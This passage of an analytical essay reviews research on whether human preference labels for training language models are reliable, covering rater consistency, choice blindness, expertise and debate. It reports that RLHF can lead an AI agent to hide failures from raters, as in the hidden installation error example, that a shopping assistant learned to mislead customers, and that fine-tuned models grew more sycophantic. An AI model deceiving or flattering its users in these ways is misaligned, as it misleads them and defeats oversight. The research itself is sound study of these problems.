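PRISM is only one dataset, and its answers are short and come from 2023 models. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, examined seven datasets without deciding in advance which features to look for. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks complex data into a small number of recognisable features, on the differences between paired responses, and had a language model describe each feature it found. About four features per pair were enough to predict the labels with two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over chance. Direct, on-topic answers and answers with structured formatting tended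 to win across the datasets, even after the researchers controlled for length. On Arena, answers with headings, lists and bold text had a win rate 19 points higher. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) likewise found that clear sections were among the best predictors of preference in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and that longer, more detailed answers were among the best in a dataset built from Reddit.

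Other features raised the win rate in one dataset and lowered it in another. Refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points on Arena, but in HH-RLHF complying with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14. Reddit users preferred slang, while PRISM participants preferred a neutral, formal tone. Combining such data can make reward models worse. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to rely on irrelevant cues such as text format.

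Labels could track helpfulness alone even if helpfulness requires different things in different settings, just as good code and a good poem have little in common. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) found such a pattern in the reasons GPT-4o inferred for 18,319 choices on Chatbot Arena (now Arena). Clarity appeared in 48% of choices, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%. Humour mattered for the arts and hardly at all for computing. These reasons are a model's guesses, which other people found plausible but the original voters never confirmed.

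Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, where a shared standard is easiest to find. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether raters reward correctness. Labels can reveal a preference for a property only if the responses within pairs differ in it. If both responses are always equally accurate, the choices can't show whether raters care about accuracy.

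### One label for helpfulness and safety

Sometimes a dataset's designers measure several properties and then merge them. *UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced a large public dataset in which GPT-4 scored four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, but not for safety. Developers often use a simplified version, described in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), in which the highest-scoring response becomes "chosen" and one of the other three, picked at random, becomes "rejected".

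*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) tested whether the resulting labels reflect quality in general by re-scoring 500 random pairs with existing reward models. Two general-purpose models ranked the chosen response higher in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, and the first was not trained on UltraFeedback. A component of the second model that rates only safety, trained on BeaverTails, agreed with the labels on 45.2% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

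The paper concludes that the labels encode one particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety. The contrast between the general scores and the safety score is large, and hard to reconcile with the labels being a universal measure of quality. The evidence that the labels favor less safe responses is weaker. Agreement with the safety score was 24 pairs below chance, which is statistically significant (p = 0.033) but mostly shows that the labels carry little information about safety as this scorer measures it. Many ordinary prompts raise no safety issue, and on those the scorer's ranking may mean very little.

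### Separate dimensions inside a reward model

A reward model outputs a single score, but it may represent several properties in computing that score. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two answers about mitochondria. The correct, short answer scores 1.23, and the wrong, long-winded one scores −0.92. These scores do not show whether the reward model favoured accuracy or brevity.

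*Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examines what reward models represent. The researchers froze each model and trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the internal state from which the model computes its score. The probe predicted how people had rated a response on one of six dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity. On the easier version of the test, the best reward model averaged 79.6% accuracy, with 91% on harmlessness but only 71% on helpfulness and 73% on correctness. No model did best on every dimension.

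Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary chat model with no reward training, averaged 75.2% as a baseline, so most of this information probably did not come from preference labels. Some of the accuracies are also suspicious. Five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which could happen if their probes always gave the more common answer. Even a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the final score may not depend on it. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) gives evidence more directly related to the score. It identified separate features for ethical considerations and for structured, analytical content, and both tended to be active in responses that people preferred.

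A single score can combine many features and still measure something coherent, as a house price reflects both size and location. The quality account holds only if raters judging the same request weigh the features of a response in roughly the same way.

### How much raters share

By that test, raters have a good deal in common. Chen and colleagues used features of the text to predict which of two responses a PRISM participant would rate higher. A simple model fitted to everyone's ratings was right 65.8% of the time. A more flexible model, also without information about the individual, did 1.11 percentage points better. Adding information from the participant's past comments or the models they had liked before improved the simple model by at most 0.13 points. Adding demographic details made the predictions worse.

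Part of the reason is that the median participant held only six conversations, too few to estimate one person's tastes. The researchers did find signs of lasting differences between people, especially in how they valued length, but these were mostly differences of degree. The average reward for extra length was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the values follow a bell curve, about nine people in ten reward length to some extent.

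Two groups of annotators can also produce similar averages while disagreeing on individual comparisons. Jha took the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these comparisons, yet their labels ranked the six models in the same order. The identical rankings are only modest evidence that the labels track a shared property, because the match was partly luck. Two of the models were 0.8 percentage points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. Jha estimates that with ten models, switching from one group to the other would change the order 86% of the time.

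In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much raters' preferences overlap. They fine-tuned one model on the pooled PRISM ratings and another to adapt to each participant, then brought back 530 of the participants after two years to talk to both without knowing which was which. Participants preferred both models to the original, but the personalised model had only a marginal advantage over the pooled one. The preferences they shared went beyond helpfulness, since both fine-tuned models had also become wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user.

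## Do raters have stable preferences to report?

On the disposition account, a preference label records what a rater tends to favour, so raters must have tendencies that last beyond a single answer. They can change their minds now and then, but if a rater's second answers to the same questions matched the first ones no more often than chance, a developer could learn nothing from the first answers about what that rater tends to favour.

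Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions even when they have no view. In 1947 the market researcher Sam Gill asked Americans a multiple-choice question about the Metallic Metals Act. About 70% gave an opinion, although no such act existed. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found that on several issues the answers were barely correlated. Many of these answers seem to have been "non-attitudes", meaning answers from people who had no real opinion on the question.

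The psychologist Paul Slovic described the milder problem of constructed preferences in 1995. A preference that someone forms while answering can depend on how the question is asked. In Slovic's experiments with Sarah Lichtenstein, people chose one option over another and then gave a higher value to the one they had rejected. Other researchers found that people choose differently when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die.

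Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two actual responses is often easier than answering an abstract survey question. They expect the most trouble with judgements about values, such as whether a response is harmful or politically neutral.

### Asking the same rater twice

The most direct test is to repeat the comparison. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this on a small scale. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, where the model had used personal information about them in only one of the answers. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had first called the response much better and fell to 59% when they had called it slightly better.

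Participants could answer "about the same", and 18% of the judgements the researchers kept were ties. Someone answering at random would therefore have repeated an earlier preference only about 41% of the time. The labels clearly carried some information about the person. But with only ten participants, the difference between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance.

Leaving ties aside, raters would agree with themselves 68% of the time if they picked their favourite response 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. They would pick the favourite twice with probability 0.64 and the other response twice with probability 0.04. They would also agree with themselves 68% of the time if they had fixed views on 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest, because half of the coin tosses would match. Every label reflects a real tendency in the first case, but about two-thirds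 of the labels reflect no preference in the second.

Telling these cases apart requires asking raters about each pair more than twice. If they judged each pair ten times, raters with an 80% tendency would give the same answer every time for about 11% of pairs, while raters with the mixture of fixed views and coin tosses would do so for about 36%.

### Conflicting scores in existing datasets

Developers rarely ask a rater the same thing twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for repeats and near-repeats. In PRISM, participants scored responses from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer various requests.

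The researchers used a small language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were. Identical prompts have a similarity of 1. The cut-off for treating two prompts as similar was 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody had scored the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the same person's scores for the two prompts differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of such differences. This was true of 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (20%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (36%).

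Neither percentage measures how often raters change their minds. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had the same response. In the other pairs, the rater scored two different texts and may have had good reason to score them differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with 20% overall. The 56% is close to the 55% they found in a robustness check covering 43,933 pairs. Most of PRISM's 8,011 conversations began with four answers to one message. Four answers make six pairs, so PRISM has about 48,000 such pairs. The robustness check covered a similar number, which suggests that it mainly compared different answers to the same message. If so, PRISM participants were supposed to give those answers different scores.

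The PluriHarms percentage has a similar problem. It covers only seven pairs of prompts, and one researcher judged only three of them to be equivalent. In another pair, both prompts were requests for a story about children tormenting a cat, but one was for a far more graphic version, so a careful rater should have scored that one higher.

The three equivalent pairs provide better evidence. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. These large gaps were rare (5%) for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. They were much more common (24%) for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one rater scored 100 and 0. The request that mentioned ignoring alarms averaged 80 and the other averaged 65, so raters tended to score it higher. Some may have thought it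 really was more dangerous. If not, a reward model trained on such scores would learn to respond to a difference in phrasing.

### The same greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100

The cleanest cases in PRISM are 44 repeats in which a person scored the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four groups.

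| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A standard reply to "Hello": scores of 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A response that merely repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a user's remark about leading an insurrection: 63 and 85 |

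The 57% is a share of cases that were already inconsistent, so it does not mean that 57% of labels are non-attitudes. The 44 cases are about 6% of the 683 candidate pairs, but 6% is not a rate of inconsistency, because the classification left out exact repeats that received similar scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues also classified the inconsistencies themselves, largely by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about such content. They classed all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar messages as non-attitudes, which is unsurprising given that rule. They acknowledge that they cannot observe what raters were thinking, and that an absent attitude and a very unstable one could produce the same scores.

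The rater may have scored the greeting inconsistently for more ordinary reasons, such as carelessness with the slider. PRISM also showed the opening answers side by side, so a standard greeting might have looked fine next to dull ones and poor next to a livelier one. Ghafouri and colleagues argue against carelessness because inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items. That makes it unlikely that these raters ignored the whole task, but they could still have cared very little about greetings.

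Even if we accept the classification, the non-attitudes occurred only in routine exchanges and factual questions, and in none of the 18 cases involving subjective questions, contested values, or creative and other tasks. In those 18 cases, raters seemed to have views but to weigh them differently on different occasions. For example, the same person could find the neutral reply about Kanye West balanced one time and evasive another.

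### Removing the inconsistent raters

Inconsistency matters more to developers if it changes the final labels. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent raters from PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

For this result, they measured inconsistency without repeating questions. They grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variation in each rater's scores within a theme by the variation in the same rater's scores on random sets of prompts. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores are no more alike within a theme than across themes. Most raters had ratios below 1, so their scores had some structure.

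A high ratio can also reflect a rater's finer distinctions between requests. Suppose one rater gives 100 to every request that mentions weapons, while another gives 20 to a question about the history of the crossbow and 100 to a request for bomb-making instructions. The second rater's scores vary more within the theme only because that rater tells the requests apart. The less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a bias towards permissiveness among unstable raters. Finer distinctions could also help explain the difference, if many of the requests were less harmful than their themes suggest.

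The detailed counts are less one-sided than the headline figure. In simulated panels of five raters, 17 verdicts changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. The choice of raters affects the verdicts, but we can't tell from these changes which panel was right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing less consistent raters would improve a reward model.

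### Swapped choices that raters did not notice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted a choice-blindness experiment from psychology. In the original, published in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters then handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the swap. Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. On four of the 20 trials, the next page showed the response the participant had rejected, under a heading saying they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice.

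Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One participant chose an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. They then saw a muddled answer that called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

Failing to report a swap doesn't show that the original choice meant little. To report one, a person has to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they picked, read the new page closely, and be willing to tell the researchers that their website is wrong. Someone could fail at any of these steps and still make the same choice the next day, just as I might forget which of two similar hotel rooms I was offered and still prefer the quieter one every time. Wu never asked participants to choose again, and leaves that test to future work.

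The written justifications support this reading, as the original choice evidently influenced many participants who did not report the swap. Language models sorted the justifications by content, and Wu checked the results. In 34.5% of the swaps, the participant's reasons fitted the response they had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. In another 21%, the reasons fitted the response on the screen, and in 35.5% they were too vague to match to either.

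The swap also has no counterpart in ordinary labelling, where the interface stores the choice as soon as the rater clicks. Wu's result is therefore better evidence against trusting raters' explanations than against trusting their choices. A developer who asks raters to justify their labels may get reasons that had no part in the decision. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which people who accepted a swapped face or political opinion later shifted towards it. If the same happens with responses, telling raters that they preferred a response could lead them to prefer it.

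AI judges had different weaknesses. Wu told 15 language models, released in 2024 and 2025, that they had picked the response they had in fact rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Some models resisted the false report by relying on their earlier explanation, which was still in the conversation. When Wu had DeepSeek-R1 give only its choice, without reasons, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Open pressure was far more effective than the false report. When the user called the other response much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model switched 91% of the time. An AI judge in a normal training pipeline faces no such user, but repeating its verdicts when left alone doesn't show that they are stable.

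### How much instability a reward model can tolerate

Wu also randomly reversed some of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 30% of the labels lowered a small model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs by only 4.5 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving at about 16% reversed labels for the smaller model and about 33% for a larger one.

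The Bradley-Terry model explains why accuracy holds up. Suppose 73% of raters prefer the warm response in the nervous presenter example, which means a score gap of 1. If 20% of all labels flip at random, the warm response still gets 64% of the labels, and the gap falls to about 0.57. The order of the two responses stays the same until half the labels flip. Shrinking every gap by the same factor need not do much harm either, because a developer can compensate by lowering β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Halving every gap has the same effect on the best policy as doubling β.

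Uneven errors are more damaging. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps, the reward model lost nearly all of its signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Raters probably waver most on close pairs, but this should do less damage than Wu's test did, because Wu reversed every label in the group and even raters with no view at all would reverse only about half of them.

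### The same people two years later

The 530 participants who returned for PRISM-X had told Kirk and colleagues almost two years earlier how they wanted a language model to behave. In that time, the share who used language models every day had risen from 5% to 32%.

Their stated wishes had changed much less. When shown what they had written in 2023, 92% of participants agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Slightly under half edited the text, mostly in small ways. When the researchers sorted the statements into themes, only the wish for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50% of participants.

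Agreeing with an old statement is easier than producing the same statement again. Wu's participants readily accepted a choice they had never made, and some of Kirk's may have agreed with their earlier words mainly because the words were theirs. The edits are somewhat stronger evidence, since people could change the text and generally changed little. Still, a person can keep the same general wishes for years and apply them inconsistently to particular responses.

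Kirk and colleagues also compared two ways of asking about the same conversations. Participants talked to four models, ranked them, and rated each from 0 to 100. The top-rated model was also the top-ranked one in 68.8% of trials, against 25% by chance. Across all four models, the two methods put roughly 79% of pairs in the same order. Because participants gave both answers in one sitting, the comparison tests whether the form of the question matters, but not whether preferences last. The two methods disagreed somewhat, as Slovic's work would lead us to expect, but the ratings and rankings plainly reflected a common judgement.

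Behaviour matched these judgements less well. The model that people chose to talk to first, or talked to most, was their stated favourite only about 30–39% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues list predicting behaviour as one sign of a genuine preference, but which model people talk to is a weak test of this, because they may be curious about a model or want to correct it.

In 2025, the same people preferred the pooled and personalised models, which were trained on the 2023 ratings, to the original model. This would be unlikely if those ratings had been mostly noise. After seeing one response from each model, participants chose the personalised model 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5% and the original 22%. After full conversations, the personalised model scored only 1.5 points higher than the pooled one on the 100-point scale, and the two did not differ significantly in the rankings.

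The tendencies people share lasted for two years, and there are hints that individual ones did too. The gain from individual data could be small because each person supplied few ratings and people's tastes overlapped a good deal, so it does not prove that personal tastes are unstable.

### Moral judgements over two weeks

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated questions often enough to observe individuals changing their answers. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, their number of dependent children and their past drinking. Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients reordered each time. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five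 sessions over up to two weeks.

On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. If the same person answered twice, as in the retest described earlier, the two answers would match roughly 89% of the time on the steadiest comparison and 68% on the least steady. These people may have been more careful than typical raters, because the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check and many others dropped out. Choosing between patients described by eight features also differs from comparing two pieces of text.

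People changed their answers more often on comparisons that were hard for them. Keswani and colleagues measured difficulty by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each person's other answers and taking the gap between the two patients' scores, with a smaller gap meaning a harder comparison. People who considered more features also gave less stable answers, as did those who took longer to decide. Slower answers usually reflect effort, so carelessness is unlikely to explain all of the changes.

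Some people also seemed to change how they decided. The researchers fitted a separate model to each session and found that a person's models agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew. Random answers can also make fitted models differ, since 60 choices are few for estimating eight weights, but they should be as hard to predict the next day as the next week. For the 153 people who were least stable on both measures, prediction errors grew with the number of questions since training in three of four tests, so at least some of them were probably changing their priorities.

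Other people came to rely more heavily on the feature they cared about most. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or they may have worked out what mattered to them by making the choices. A developer would want to ignore a change caused by tiredness but learn from one caused by better self-understanding. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. Wu's experiment suggests treating those reasons with some caution.

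### Can a model of random choice absorb the inconsistency?

A defender of current methods can reply that these findings are expected. Random-utility models, such as the Bradley-Terry model, assume as Thurstone did that an option's value to a person fluctuates. They therefore predict more reversals on close comparisons than on clear ones, which is what Keswani and colleagues found. On this view, reversals are useful information about how close two responses are in value.

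The reply works well for ordinary wavering. It works less well for the reactor prompts, where a change of wording moved the average by 15 points, or for people whose priorities drifted between sessions, because fluctuations around a fixed value would not produce either pattern. Developers could add terms to the model for each rater, question or wording. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that these models could fit the data, but object that different kinds of inconsistency need different remedies. A developer should discard a score that reflects no view, and should rewrite a question whose wording distorts the answers. A term for wording would measure the size of the shift, but someone would still have to decide whether it was an error or part of what raters care about.

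Stable preferences are also hard to detect in practice because most datasets contain only one label from each rater on each pair. Suppose 80 of 100 raters choose response A over response B. Those 80 might always choose A and the other 20 always choose B, or all 100 might choose A 80% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model gives both groups the same score gap, about 1.39, but a model adapted to each rater could help the first group a great deal and the second not at all.

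Asking everyone again would distinguish the two groups, because everyone in the first would repeat their answer and only about 68% of the second would. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a project with 10,000 ratings would add about $250 to a $5,000 budget. They caution that a few repeats can identify raters who answer at random, but can't show whether a rater changed an answer because they had no view or because they weighed real considerations differently.

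## Do labels match what raters would judge with more time and information?

On the considered-judgement account, the rater who chose the praise for the loss-making subscription box made a mistake if they would have chosen the warning with more time, facts or expertise, or after seeing what happened to the business. An ideal experiment would give raters one of these, hold the rest constant, and count how many labels changed.

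Some labels would change if raters simply judged again. In the small retest described earlier, raters had learned nothing new, but they repeated their preference only 68% of the time after three days. Researchers can therefore attribute changes to reflection only if they have a comparison group or if the changes run mostly in one direction.

### More time

There is little direct evidence on whether more time would change raters' labels. A direct test would give some raters thirty seconds per pair and others ten minutes, but the closest results come from observing how raters read and from studies of other tasks.

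Raters leave some text unread. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people compare responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on a page that blurred text until they moved the mouse over it. People skipped more words towards the end of a response, especially in the one they rejected. A rater who stops early could easily miss a table of costs. But raters who agreed with each other covered no more of the text than raters who disagreed, and they read slightly faster. Hard pairs probably slow raters down and also make them disagree, so the difference in speed doesn't mean that extra time makes labels worse.

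*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people with enough time did better than people in a hurry on a related task, judging the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of sources.

Time can also change the standard people apply. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an experiment in which Flanagan and colleagues asked people whether someone had broken a rule. People who had to wait 15 seconds relied more on the rule's wording than people who had to answer within 4 seconds. If raters treat their guidelines the same way, those who take more time will follow the text more closely, which will improve their labels only if the guidelines are well written.

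### Missing facts

More time doesn't help a rater who cannot see the relevant fact. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyzed mathematically what RLHF does when raters see only part of what happened. In their example, an AI agent tries to install software and fails. It can leave the error message on the screen or send it where the user will never look. A rater who sees no error can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried the installation.

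Suppose a failed installation is worth −1 and an untouched computer is worth 0. A rater who sees no error thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent touched nothing, so that rater values the hidden failure at 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2 and the visible failure at −1. The gap is 0.8, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the rater will prefer the hidden failure 69% of the time. A rater who saw everything would value both failures at −1.

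Lang and colleagues use the term "overestimation error" for this gap between how good the behaviour looks and how good it is. They prove that if the same events always look the same to the rater, any policy that is optimal according to such labels but not in fact must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Deceptive inflation means making the work look better than it is, and overjustification means giving up real performance to make a good impression, for example by filling the log with needless detail. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the raters are already judging sensibly from what they see. If developers knew what raters believed on seeing each log, they could sometimes recover the true values from the labels, but in other cases the labels don't contain enough information. The proof doesn't show how common the error is.

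### Advice and debate

Raters may get the missing facts from an AI. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of providing them. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, then chose again after either reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioning a single copy that argued for one side. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. One-sided advice made no significant difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

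The debate group had started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain could have come from people guessing again. A separate group that read debates before discussing them rose from 52.0% to 63.0%, but the rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and the discussion itself did not improve accuracy.

Earlier experiments had similar results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%. One-sided advice lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9% among people who started with mainstream views. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which used language models as judges, debate beat one-sided advice in three of five model pairings, mainly because judges stopped endorsing wrong answers. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped AI judges less and sometimes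 made them less accurate.

Raters can also use an AI fact-checker, but it may not help where they need it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that unaided raters were more accurate than the AI on the cases where the AI was least confident.

These questions all had a right answer, so the quality account explains the gains equally well. The gains don't show how labels would change on matters such as how gently to treat a nervous beginner.

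### Expertise

Comparing experts with crowdworkers is an imperfect test because the two groups may differ in their tastes as well as their knowledge. The account is about what the same rater would judge with an expert's knowledge.

Experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of MultiPref comparisons. That share rises to 23.6% when Jha also counts cases where only one group called a tie. Jha then ran the same analysis on MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots, using verdicts from MT-Bench's authors and from experts they had recruited. Those groups gave different verdicts on 30.5% of 246 comparisons and chose opposite winners on 8.5%. Both groups had a claim to expertise, yet they differed about as much as the experts and crowdworkers did, so it is hard to attribute the MultiPref gap to expertise.

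The gap is much wider for some criteria. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) measured agreement with experts using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Crowdworkers had an alpha of −0.35 when rating whether a summary was consistent with its source, while Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model, had an alpha of 0.65. The crowdworkers' most common score was 4 on every criterion, while the experts' most common score varied by criterion, so the crowdworkers may not have been distinguishing between the criteria at all. Part of the gap could be a difference in strictness, which lowers alpha but would cancel out when a rater compares two summaries.

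Crowdworkers also read tone differently from experts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that in 48% of conversations where experts had judged a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the same reply validated the other person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. Expertise does seem to bring people to a shared reading here, although the experts could also have learned it from the same training.

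### Consequences that appear later

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that later information can overturn a judgement. They trained two versions of Llama 3 8B as shopping assistants, one on feedback given straight after each conversation and the other on hindsight feedback, given after a simulation had shown how the purchase turned out. A larger language model played the customer and supplied the feedback, so the training used no human labels.

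Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one assistant or the other. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and could learn about the products only by asking the assistant. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the item.

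| Assistant's training | First rating | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% | −0.16 |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% | 0.43 |

True utility is −1 if the customer buys a product that fails the requirement, 0 if they buy nothing, and up to 1 if they buy a suitable product, with higher values the closer its price is to that of the cheapest suitable one. The first ratings barely differed, so nobody could have told from them that one assistant was misleading its customers. The second group serves as a comparison, which most studies lack. Its ratings stayed level, so being asked again does not explain why the first group's ratings fell.

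The experiment was well suited to producing a reversal because each person had one requirement that determined whether the purchase was good, and one of the assistants had learned to please customers on the spot. Ordinary preference labels might change much less.

Liang and colleagues also explain why even an imperfect simulation can help. A rater who has to predict how a purchase will turn out relies partly on what the assistant said, so the assistant can raise its score by making the rater optimistic. A simulator that never sees the conversation may predict badly, but the assistant gains nothing by trying to mislead it.

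In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate their own chatbot conversations twice. A browser extension prompted them when a conversation ended and again when a related email appeared, on average 44 hours later. Their trust in the response changed in 40 of 71 cases and fell in 32 of those (p = 0.045). One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy no longer existed.

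This is weak evidence of a general pattern. There was no comparison group, and the second prompt asked whether people would now rate the conversation differently, which invites a change. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, but the result was not significant (p = 0.068), so the changes probably came from only a few people. Gebreegziabher and colleagues do not try to determine which rating is correct.

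### Quick choices and reflective ones

Some economists choose between a person's quick and slow judgements. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A host who concludes that the guest loves crisps will refill the bowl, even though the guest may be hoping someone will take it away.

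In this model of social media, each user has an impulsive self, called system 1, and a reflective self, called system 2. If a post appeals to system 1, the user automatically continues to the next one. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to keep scrolling. After each post, there is some chance that system 2 has had enough, and any more posts only waste the user's time.

Suppose system 2 wants five posts on average, each worth 0.5 more than whatever else the user could be doing, and each unwanted post subtracts 1 from the visit's value. If half of all posts appeal to system 1, the user sees one unwanted post on average, so the average visit lasts six posts and is worth 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. If the platform raises that share to 70%, the average visit grows to 7.3 posts but is worth only about 0.2. Engagement keeps climbing until the share reaches roughly 71%, then collapses because visits do more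 harm than good and system 2 stops opening the app.

If better posts raised system 2's preferred number to 6.3, visits would also lengthen to 7.3, and each would be worth about 2.2. The platform cannot tell from visit length alone which change it has made. Preference labels are ambiguous in the same way, since raters can pick the praise for different reasons.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones. That is easy to accept for decisions about eating crisps, but harder for a rater who first found a response cruel and later talked themselves out of it.

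### Does reflection have an endpoint?

The account also assumes that reflection leads to a single verdict. Suppose two raters read the baker's cost table. One then talks to an accountant who stresses the loss, and the other to a coach who has watched beginners give up after harsh criticism. Both raters have learned more, but they may now disagree more than they did before. A single rater who heard both advisers might side with whichever spoke last.

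Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously because earlier work had found that judges can favour the second speaker. Jha found that three language models used as judges reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of comparisons when the two responses swapped places. De Langis and colleagues found no bias towards the first or second response among their human raters, though they did not test the order of arguments.

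The source of the information can also influence raters' judgments. In one experiment from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to judge 17% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time when it was available. Correct answers fell from 28% to 10%, so the advice was evidently poor, yet average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. A rater who consulted an AI before labelling could mistakenly feel that they had thought the matter through.

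People may also misjudge the reasons for their own preferences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people named urgency as the main reason they wanted help with an email, but urgency did not predict their preferences at all. Asking raters to reflect may therefore produce the answer expected of a careful professional rather than their own preference.

One reply is that raters do not have to agree on every pair after reflection. The label favoring the praise is still wrong if nearly all raters abandon it after noticing the $4 loss, whichever adviser they hear first. If their judgment depends on the order of the arguments, a developer can record that the pair has no settled answer. Disagreement among experts would then be part of the result, much as *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats it as something to understand and not merely noise to remove.

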